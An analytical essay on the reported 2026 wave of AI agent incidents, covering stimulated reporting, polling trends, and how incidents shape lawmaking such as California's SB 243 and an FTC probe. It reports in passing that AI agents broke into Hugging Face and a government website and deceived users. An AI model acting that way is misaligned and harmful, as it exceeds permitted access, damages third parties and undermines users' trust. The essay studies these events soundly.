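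Daily totals would also help show whether greater attention explains the rise. The attack on Hugging Face became public on 16 July, so a rise already under way in early July could not have been a response to it, while a jump in the second half of the month would look much more like a response.

The Observatory also found that a growing proportion of its cases involved more serious deception or misalignment. This is some evidence that attention alone doesn't explain the rise, since we might expect publicity to bring in trivial complaints. But people may choose to post the experiences that most resemble the alarming ones in the news. Most people who reported cases in 2026 were software developers, who follow AI news closely.

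### Toyota's runaway cars

Safety regulators have long known that publicity about a problem can increase reports of it even when the problem hasn't grown, an effect called stimulated reporting. A well-documented example began on 28 August 2009, when a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family. A dealer had fitted the wrong floor mat, which trapped the accelerator pedal. One of the victims had phoned the emergency services from the moving car, and broadcasters played the recording across the country.

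That autumn, Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats, and in January 2010 it recalled millions more over pedals that could stick. Congress held hearings in February. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, received a large number of complaints of unintended acceleration, and many people suspected a hidden fault in the electronics that control the throttle.

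NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic fault. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing dangerous high-speed acceleration, though they added that failing to find one did not prove it impossible. The floor mats and the sticking pedals remained the only known defects. NHTSA concluded that publicity was the main reason for the timing and volume of the complaints. Most complaints involved cars that had been standing still or moving very slowly, and the most likely explanation for many of these was that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Data recorders showed no braking in 35 of 58 crashes that drivers had blamed on unintended acceleration.

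The surge therefore misled people about the size of the problem and much of its cause, but the original alarm was justified. The trapped pedal had killed four people, and in 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge of misleading the public about the mechanical defects. Some suspicion of the electronics also persisted. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified that the throttle code was defective.

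Publicity is a less obvious explanation for a rise in AI incidents than it was for the jump in Toyota complaints. The number of Toyotas on American roads hardly changed between the summer of 2009 and the following spring, and they were largely the same cars, so the complaints could not have jumped because of a sudden increase in driving. The use of AI agents, however, can grow quickly within a few months, and developers can replace the model behind a product overnight, either of which could also increase the number of incidents.

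The evidence also differs in quality. Toyota owners usually reported what they remembered of a few frightening seconds, and investigators needed the car's recorder to check their accounts. The Observatory's cases normally come with a screenshot, so readers can see some of what the AI system wrote. But a screenshot cannot show what the user left out or how many uneventful sessions came before it.

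### What would settle the question

Reports can rise in all three of the situations below, so researchers need to know the other two quantities as well.

| Cause of the rise | Reports | Actual incidents | Incidents per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report more | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| People use AI more | Up | Up | Unchanged |
| AI systems misbehave more readily | Up | Up | Up |

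The most useful data would come from randomly chosen sessions with AI agents, checked for misbehaviour whether or not the user had complained. AI companies have the logs for this and could also supply the missing denominator. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, and the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). A large number of flagged episodes is still only a numerator, and the companies would need to apply the same standard every month to produce a meaningful trend.

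Outside researchers could do something similar on a smaller scale by recruiting a fixed group of developers who agree to record every session. Epidemiologists use selected clinics in this way to follow an epidemic without relying on whoever decides to seek help. Simon Mylius, who co-wrote *Scheming in the wild*, told Booth he was working on a framework that uses disease surveillance methods to interpret incident reports.

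Suppose the group recorded 100,000 sessions a month and agents deceived their users in one in every 1,000 sessions. Researchers would expect about 100 cases a month, and a doubling of the rate would stand out. But if a serious break-in happened once in ten million sessions, the group would expect one about every eight years. For events that rare, researchers would have to search the companies' full logs or rely on experiments.

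They would also need to break the results down by model and by task. People give harder work to more capable agents, so the average rate could rise even if every model behaved as well as before on the same task. The average could also fall because millions of new users gave agents easy tasks, even as the agents with access to live databases became more dangerous.

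## Did the incidents of 2026 change public opinion?

Americans viewed AI negatively in the autumn of 2026, but much of the decline in opinion came before OpenAI's announcement in July. When pollsters repeated a question during the months of disclosures, the answers changed by only a few points. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published that September, shows a much larger shift, but over three years.

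### Alarming headlines

Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), published on 18 September, reported the results of a single Politico poll. The word "now" implies that most Americans had not been terrified before, which one poll cannot establish. Two days earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which does not mean they were terrified. A majority already saw a danger in May 2023, when 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation (The Star, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023).

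A poll can show a change in opinion only if the same question was asked earlier, and comparing figures from different polls can be misleading. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. In October the figure was 64% in a poll by the AP-NORC Center, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The difference may come from the answers offered rather than from people becoming calmer after the summer's break-ins. YouGov's three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 100%, so its figures include nobody who was unsure. Polls that let people say they don't know usually get smaller shares for every other answer.

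Another two polls, a month apart, probably asked different questions about AI's impact on society, so the 18-point gap between them is weak evidence of a change in opinion. In September, 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that the impact was negative. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported on a poll that Ipsos had also helped to run. NewsRadio WFLA's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, put the negative share at 57%. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) gives what seems to be another reading of the Reuters/Ipsos question, with 35% negative, 10% positive and a majority who thought the impact was mixed. If the October poll did not offer "mixed" as an answer, many of those people would have had to choose a side.

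Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative views of AI than positive ones in all five. Roser also found that many people chose a middle answer. In one of the surveys, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

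Even two polls by the same organisation can be hard to compare. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the organisation's March poll, 80% said they were concerned about AI. This doesn't show that concern fell by seven points, because the March question covered every kind of worry about AI and the September question covered only one.

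A poll's publication date can also be misleading. Pew Research Center (2026) reported on 18 August, during the "rogue AI" coverage, that young adults were increasingly wary of AI. But Pew had conducted the survey from 22 to 28 June, before Hugging Face or OpenAI had announced anything.

### The same question, asked again

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September, which Quinnipiac called little changed. For the March poll, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The share expecting more good was 34% in both 2026 polls. Pessimism rose by 11 points in the year before the incidents and did not rise afterwards.

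Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found a similar decline in opinion of AI. The share of respondents who thought AI does more harm than good in general rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. It had been 40% in 2023, so the sharp turn against AI since 2025 returned opinion to about where it was. Semafor was reporting the result by 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, so most if not all of the interviews probably took place before the announcement.

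An agent that breaks into Hugging Face doesn't affect most people's daily lives, so they could become more worried about AI's long-term effects without changing their answer to Quinnipiac's question. A question about society as a whole is more likely to show that change, and Reuters/Ipsos has asked one since March.

*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters report, compares the 39% who saw a negative impact in September with 36% in August. The September poll surveyed 1,277 American adults online over the four days to 20 September, with a 3-point margin of error. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between the two is about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the 3-point rise could be chance.

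Reuters also reported that 39% was the highest figure since March, which adds only a little evidence of a change in opinion. If the pollsters asked once a month, September was the seventh reading, and the latest of seven readings will be the highest about one time in seven even when opinion is not changing.

Many people had already heard about the attack on Hugging Face by August, so the August comparison is a better test of whether the later disclosures and the September warnings changed opinion than of whether the incidents as a whole did.

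| Question | Readings |
|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026, published by late July) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023), 61% (September 2026) |
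| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023), 44% (September 2026) |

The Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos results are compatible. If Quinnipiac's September poll had about the same margin of error as its March one, the true change behind its 2-point drop could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. A real increase of about 2 points in negative opinion would fit both polls. An increase of 10 points would be very hard to reconcile with either, unless people's fears for society had changed differently from their expectations for their own lives.

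YouGov described a faster change in its American poll of 18 to 21 September, headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same month, after a week of prominent warnings. But in December 2025, 75% of 1,287 UK adults had already told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Any later increase might therefore consist mainly of concerned people becoming very concerned.

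A before-and-after comparison is more convincing with at least two earlier surveys, since they show which way opinion was already moving. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) provides a good baseline. The centre surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second round had a margin of error of 3.5 points and ended two days before OpenAI's announcement. Between rounds, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. If a later survey found another fall, it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the break-ins. Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI are snapshots and that comparable data over long periods are rare.

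The October polls by AP-NORC and ABC, and Roser's November comparison, show that Americans remained negative about AI after the September warnings. Because their questions differ from those in the table, these sources do not show whether the small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos figure lasted.

### How many people were paying attention?

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had kept up with reports that leading AI companies wanted development to slow down and oversight to become stricter. People often overstate how closely they follow the news, and the question covered only the companies' appeals, which are one part of the "rogue AI" story. Even so, many people outside the technology industry had clearly heard about it.

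If so many people heard the warnings, lack of exposure is unlikely to be the main reason opinion moved so little. Most people may have already made up their minds, since four in five were concerned about AI in March. The questions may also be too coarse to measure changes in how strongly people feel. Someone who went from uneasy to frightened over the summer would have told Reuters/Ipsos both times that AI's impact was negative.

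The small change is evidence against the idea that a cascade turned a contented public against AI in a few weeks. A cascade could still have intensified existing fears or changed what people were willing to say in front of others, but these polls measured neither.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, according to YouGov, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

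The division is real, but YouGov's two polls are too far apart to show whether the incidents caused it. Liberal concern may have climbed steadily for three years, or jumped after July. The people who call themselves liberal may also have changed. The conservative figure is slightly more informative, because it was no higher after a summer of break-ins than in 2023. Either the incidents had little effect on conservatives' fear of extinction, or that fear had fallen earlier and the incidents raised it again.

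Other polls show that a party gap existed before July. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 42% of independents and 28% of Republicans. In YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, which used a different question, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious.

The parties disagree more about how serious the danger is than about whether there is one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. In YouGov's May poll of 1,549 people, which had a margin of error of 3.5 points, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

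Kahan and his colleagues' work on cultural cognition may explain the growing split over extinction. People who trust or distrust technology companies for political reasons may draw different lessons from the same break-in. To test this, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after an incident and record what each had heard about it, because liberals and conservatives also get their news from different places.

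### Did rogue agents crowd out other worries?

Some critics of the "rogue AI" story fear that it distracts the public from more ordinary harms, such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. The polls show little sign that this happened. In September, after two months of stories about agents that attacked real companies without being told to, Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents still worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

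CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's result, because someone can worry about both dangers and still choose human misuse when forced to pick one. Quinnipiac's question is the better guide to priorities, but there is no earlier result to compare it with, so the share choosing autonomous agents may have been much smaller in the spring.

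Job losses were a leading worry before the incidents. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Job losses still featured prominently in the CBS poll in September and the October poll reported by NewsRadio WFLA, and the October report also mentioned hacking.

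Opposition to data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, also continued through the summer. In March, 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community and 24% supported it. Opponents mostly cited electricity costs and water use. In October, ABC News reported that most Americans opposed building more of them. We can't tell whether opposition grew, because the two questions were different, but the incidents with rogue agents evidently did not displace concerns about electricity costs.

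Experiments can test the distraction argument more directly, because researchers randomly assign the stories people see. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers published their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

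The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about extinction means worrying less about other things.

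The experiments only partly resemble the summer of 2026. Reading a few headlines in a survey is much weaker exposure than months of reports that friends and colleagues are also discussing. The experiments also relied on a distinction between immediate harms and catastrophic risks, which the break-ins blur. The attack on Hugging Face did immediate harm to a real company, but many experts presented it as a preview of catastrophe, so a story about it might increase both kinds of concern.

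Surveys also let people say they are worried about everything, but someone with one vote, one donation to make or half an hour to read the news has to choose among those worries. A person who spends that half hour reading about rogue agents may never get to a report about biased software, even if they would tell a pollster that bias worries them just as much.

An experiment could measure that trade-off by asking participants to divide a fixed budget among several AI problems. One group might first read about a single break-in, and another about several under the heading "rogue AI". A third could read the same list with an explanation that one contractor's mistake caused most of them. If the second group moved money from fraud or discrimination to rogue agents and the third did not, that would be evidence that how journalists group incidents affects the public's priorities. Repeating the exercise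 a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

Public demand for regulation was also strong before the summer. In March, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People could support such rules because they feared rogue agents, or because they worried about fraud or unfair hiring systems.

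## Do vivid incidents change what lawmakers and regulators work on?

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before the summer of 2026, so a law or investigation that followed the break-ins might have come anyway. An incident can give officials a new subject, speed up something they already planned, or shape what they require of companies. In the AI cases so far, incidents mostly affected what officials worked on and when. Much of what they required came from existing proposals and from bargaining with industry.

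### How an incident opens a window

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of why some problems reach the top of a government's agenda while others wait for years. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the theory's three "streams". The problem stream is the recognition that something is wrong and that policymakers should deal with it. The policy stream consists of worked-out proposals, and the politics stream includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. When a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly.

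Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. Advocates often have a proposal ready before one happens. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes how advocates present the event as proof that existing policy failed, and argue that their proposal would have prevented it or reduced the harm. Opponents try to slow the process until alarm fades and people begin to notice what the proposal would cost.

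Birkland had earlier narrowed Kingdon's definition so that researchers could measure these effects. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests future harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He added "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will get.

The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, credits outrage over the spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also led to rapid changes in aviation security, but officials had already debated many of the ideas after earlier disasters, including the crash of TWA Flight 800.

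Most events have much less effect. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites research which found that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that experience of a problem usually has to build up first. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because the subject is so contentious. Even when a new law passes, officials may not have learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters simply give more money to existing institutions.

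AI incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition. The public didn't hear about Gemini's May 2026 break-ins until September, so the disclosure was the event for lawmakers. A lawsuit can also serve as the event when it makes a private tragedy public months later.

### What Congress did after five disasters

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested whether disasters change how politicians vote, using 380 environmental votes in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of these votes came soon after the Love Canal scare, the Three Mile Island accident, the Bhopal chemical leak, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez spill, and concerned the same kind of danger as the event. Kahn compared how each representative voted on these fifteen bills with their votes on other environmental bills in the same year.

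Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on bills tied to disasters than on ordinary environmental bills. Kahn attributes this to a change in which bills reached a vote. Sponsors of the bills tied to disasters took the pro-environment side 73% of the time over their careers, compared with 57% for sponsors of ordinary environmental bills. Committed environmentalists apparently used the disasters to propose more ambitious measures, which were harder to pass.

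After the Three Mile Island accident, the House voted 254 to 135 in November 1979 to reject a six-month moratorium on permits to build nuclear plants. It approved an extra $5 million to train nuclear inspectors by 350 votes to 10. Congressional attention to the accident later faded, with hearings mentioning it 52 times in the Congress of 1979–80 and three times in that of 1987–88.

Fifteen votes are a small sample, and the results varied around the average. Representatives were more supportive than usual of bills connected with Love Canal and Bhopal. Still, the study is a good reason not to measure an incident's influence by the number of bills introduced after it. A burst of AI bills after the 2026 break-ins could come mostly from legislators who already wanted strict rules.

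### Where the clean-up money went

Love Canal did lead to lasting spending, through the Superfund law on hazardous waste sites. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi later examined 150 of the sites that the law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to clean up, combining the agency's risk assessments with census data on nearby residents.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports researchers' estimates that the clean-ups would cost $2.2 billion and prevent 731 cases of cancer, an average of about $3 million per case. At about half the sites, however, each clean-up was expected to prevent less than a tenth of one case. The cost per case exceeded $100 million at 101 of the 145 sites where the clean-up would prevent any cancer.

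The average looks reasonable because a few sites were very dangerous. Porter's *Calculating Risks*, a review of Hamilton and Viscusi's book, quotes their finding that 95% of the spending removed only 0.5% of the cancer risk.

| Share of spending | Cost | Cancer cases prevented | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most effective 5% | $110 million | About 727 | About $150,000 |
| The other 95% | $2.09 billion | About 4 | About $570 million |

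Even these figures may make the programme look more effective than it was. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, explain that the EPA multiplied several cautious estimates, such as the highest concentration of a chemical found at a site and a high level of exposure to it. If four such quantities are independent and each has a 5% chance of exceeding the agency's estimate, the chance that all four do so is about six in a million. The agency also counted risks to people who might one day live on a site, although fewer than twenty of the 150 sites had residents. In one case, a judge found that the agency wanted to protect children who might eat contaminated dirt in an uninhabited swamp.

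Public alarm is only part of the explanation. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational*, analysed decisions at 130 sites and found that the risk levels regulators aimed for depended largely on political factors and on biases in how people perceive risk, some of them consistent with the availability heuristic. But Congress had also ordered permanent clean-ups in 1986, partly because it suspected the Reagan administration of favouring polluters. The research is strong evidence that a programme created during a scare can spend most of its money on small risks. It is weaker evidence of how much the scare contributed to that spending, because it did not compare spending before and after Love Canal.

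Katherine Probst's review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "The Superfund Debate", criticized Hamilton and Viscusi for counting only cancer, when the main danger at many expensive mining sites is lead's effect on the nervous system. They also judged a clean-up by the total number of illnesses it prevented, while the EPA considered the risk to each exposed person. Under their approach, the government might leave pollution in place "unless its victims are lucky enough to be many in number". Choosing between these measures is a question of values. Her objections weaken the claim that the money was wasted, but they don't change the finding that most of it prevented very few cancers.

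AI regulators face a similar choice. They might first address a chatbot that contributes to a few deaths if they give more weight to the worst individual harm, or a voice-cloning scam that robs thousands of people if they give more weight to the total harm.

### Two deaths and a chatbot law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is the clearest documented case of an incident leading to an official act. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill on 30 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*.

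Setzer's death clearly helped to set the bill's subject, and the evidence for this goes beyond the dates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, discusses the death at length and says that such incidents made action more urgent. Padilla cited the death as his reason for the bill, and Garcia testified in support of it.

A second death influenced the debate but could not have inspired the bill. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. In a 27 August letter to colleagues, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) argued that the bill needed to keep covering general-purpose chatbots because of what happened to Adam. Kingdon's theory describes this well, because an advocate used a new event to defend an existing proposal.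 The final law's definition is broad enough to cover a general chatbot that can sustain a relationship with a user, though it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

Other parts of the bill became weaker between its March text and the version that became law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

| Subject | Bill in March 2025 | Law signed in October 2025 |
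|---|---|---|
| Addictive design | Operators must try to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Regular audits | None |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For anyone who might otherwise be misled; every three hours for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol that refers users to crisis services | A similar protocol, which must also aim to prevent harmful content |
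| Reports to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | From July 2027, how often the operator referred users to crisis services, and its protocols |
| Sexual content | No specific duty | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |

Padilla's letter listed the prevention of "addictive engagement patterns" among the bill's safeguards, but the version of 4 September, about a week later, no longer included it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) reports that amendments in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, had "significantly" narrowed the requirements. Opponents included technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, which argued that several provisions would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

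The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1. The Senate voted for it 28 to 5 in June and 33 to 3 in September. The publicity about Adam Raine may have won some of the extra Senate votes, but so may the weaker text, and the totals don't show how much either mattered.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the California State Assembly's *Governor's Veto* (2025), AB 1064 would have banned companion chatbots for children if it was foreseeable that the chatbots would encourage self-harm or engage in sexual interactions. The same deaths were behind both bills, so the deaths cannot explain why only one became law. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, wrote that the governor had largely sided with the technology groups that lobbied on the bills. A child-safety advocate quoted in Newsday called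 SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", while OpenAI praised it.

### Would the law have helped?

SB 243 addresses part of what went wrong in Setzer's case. Padilla's office wrote that the chatbot failed to direct Setzer to help when he said he was struggling, and the law requires operators to have a protocol for directing such users to help. It also lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives companies a reason to follow the protocol.

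It fits Adam Raine's case less well. OpenAI said that ChatGPT already referred people to crisis helplines, but that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company could therefore have the required protocol and still fail the users who depend on the chatbot most. The legislature had removed independent audits, which might have tested for this. A reminder that the chatbot is artificial helps users who have lost sight of that, but it may do little for those who are attached to the chatbot despite knowing it.

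The lawmakers knew of several terrible cases, but they also did not know how often chatbots worsened a suicidal crisis or helped someone through one. The reports due from 2027 will only partly fill this gap, because they will include the number of referrals but not the number of people who used the chatbots. They will also leave out how often the chatbot brought up suicide, the count in the original bill that came closest to measuring the chatbot's own conduct.

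The break-ins did not push chatbots off the agenda in Sacramento. SB 1119, a follow-up bill on children's safety, had already passed the state Senate 39 to 0 when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analysed it for a hearing on 1 July 2026. The hearing came two weeks before anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face heard about the attack on Hugging Face, so "rogue AI" coverage did not create this support. In September, the California Courts Newsroom's *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026) reported that legislators had passed several measures to limit how chatbot makers and social media companies treat children.

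The deaths also influenced federal officials. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* links testimony by bereaved and injured families to investigations by Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC announced an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots on the day California's legislature finished work on SB 243.

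### Sexual deepfakes

Fake sexual images made with AI also led to a federal law. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make nude pictures of her and other girls from ordinary photographs. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it that May.

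For years, members of Congress had been proposing federal bans on sharing intimate images without consent. Cases involving AI-generated images added new victims and drew unusually broad support for a ban. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or fake, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

The removal rule fits the harm fairly well. A victim mainly needs the pictures taken down, however the offender made them, so it makes sense to cover real and fake images in one law. But the rule applies only after someone has published a picture, and doesn't stop an AI tool from producing it.

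This limitation became obvious in January 2026, when users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Parliament had approved an offence of creating intimate images without consent in 2025, and the British government said it would bring it into force. The European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms.

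The scandal affected the timing of these measures much more than their content. Both investigations used powers the authorities already had, and Parliament had already enacted the new British offence. The speed of the response suggests that an incident helps a regulator most when the law is ready and only the will to use it is missing. The offence applies to the user who asks for an image, while the investigations examine whether the company should have released a tool that would make one.

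### After the break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face and the later disclosures gave officials in Washington a subject few had dealt with. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

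The timing of the investigation and its request for documents about incidents suggest that the break-ins influenced it, though they probably did not decide its legal form. The FTC used its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which mainly protects consumers. But the victims of the break-ins were other organisations, and most of the break-ins began with badly configured test machines. Consumer law can deal with a company that misled its customers about its safeguards, but it is an indirect way to make a contractor disconnect a machine from the internet. This poor fit matters less in an investigation than in a statute, because an investigation gathers facts before anyone chooses a remedy.

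The politics stream was also less favourable in Washington than in Sacramento. Vice President JD Vance had told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A vivid incident can make that position harder to defend, but Kingdon's theory gives no reason to expect an incident alone to open a policy window. Three Mile Island is a discouraging precedent for advocates of new rules. Birkland argues that the accident had limited results partly because its effects were intangible and partly because people had already taken sides over nuclear power.

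The OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government website may have prompted the Australian government's plan for an AI safety regulator, or it may have given ministers a good reason to announce something they already wanted. Cabinet papers or earlier drafts of the plan could show which.

### One story, separate laws

In 2025, California's legislature wrote separate bills for different problems involving AI and data. A broad story about dangerous AI could instead lead lawmakers to put such problems into one bill with one remedy. When the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced Newsom's decisions on children's online safety that October, the list included companion chatbots, the developers of large AI models, data brokers, data breaches and police use of AI. Listing them together could make them look like parts of one problem, but each had its own bill, with its own definitions and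 duties.

The drafting process may explain this. A journalist can put a teenager's death and a sandbox escape under one headline, but a legislator has to specify who must do what, and opponents will point out any duty that makes no sense for their product. SB 243, for example, has specific exemptions for video games, voice assistants and customer service bots.

The FTC's investigation comes closer to lumping different problems together, since a company's privacy policy has little to do with why its agents broke into a server. But a broad request for documents does much less harm than a badly designed law, and it could reveal a common cause, such as managers who ignored several kinds of warnings. A settlement that imposed the same remedy for every problem the agency found would be a better reason for concern.

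### Do official priorities match recorded harms?

The most visible official acts on AI since 2025 concern children and chatbots, sexual images, and the conduct of the companies that build the most capable models. The AI Incident Database contains a different mix of incidents. Among its new entries for May to July 2026, scams, impersonation and political influence operations outnumbered cases involving AI agents and cybersecurity by almost five to one.

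This does not show that officials have the wrong priorities. The database counts a death and a faked advertisement as one entry each, and a government may reasonably put the death first. Fraud is already a crime with or without AI, so a lack of new laws on AI scams may only mean that the old ones still work. The entries also describe past harm, while rules for the most capable models are meant to prevent much greater future harm.

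The comparison also depends on how incidents are defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that databases with different definitions may capture different events, and that in law the definition also determines who has duties and who is liable. If officials used one of these databases to set their budgets, the editors' choice of definition would affect public spending.

Lawmakers and regulators are most likely to overlook harms that produce no distinct event. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved, and so can hardly sue or testify about it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal became a political crisis only after years of damage.

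No one has measured how regulators divided their staff, money or time among AI problems before and after any of these incidents. We therefore don't know whether work on the break-ins took resources away from fraud or discrimination, or whether agencies did more in total. The Superfund research shows that this kind of misallocation is possible, but it covers only one American programme and one kind of hazard.

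Researchers could start with public records. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often infectious diseases appeared in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and compared the counts with the number of cases of each disease. A similar study of AI could count hearings, speeches and enforcement actions on fraud, discrimination, chatbots and loss of control in each month before and after July 2026. If attention to loss of control rose while attention to the other subjects fell below its earlier trend, that would be evidence that loss of control had displaced them. Agencies' staffing records would be better evidence than speeches, because giving a speech takes a legislator very little effort.

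### Would regulators otherwise ignore AI?

Advocates of regulation can reply that without vivid incidents, officials would neglect AI altogether rather than address it calmly and rationally. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that high-profile incidents had already played a key role in AI policy. Its examples include resistance to a discriminatory algorithm that the British government used to sort visa applications, and a Californian law that requires some automated accounts to identify themselves. Public alarm does not always favour the most dramatic danger, since these incidents drew attention to discrimination and lack of transparency rather than to the prospect of machines escaping control.

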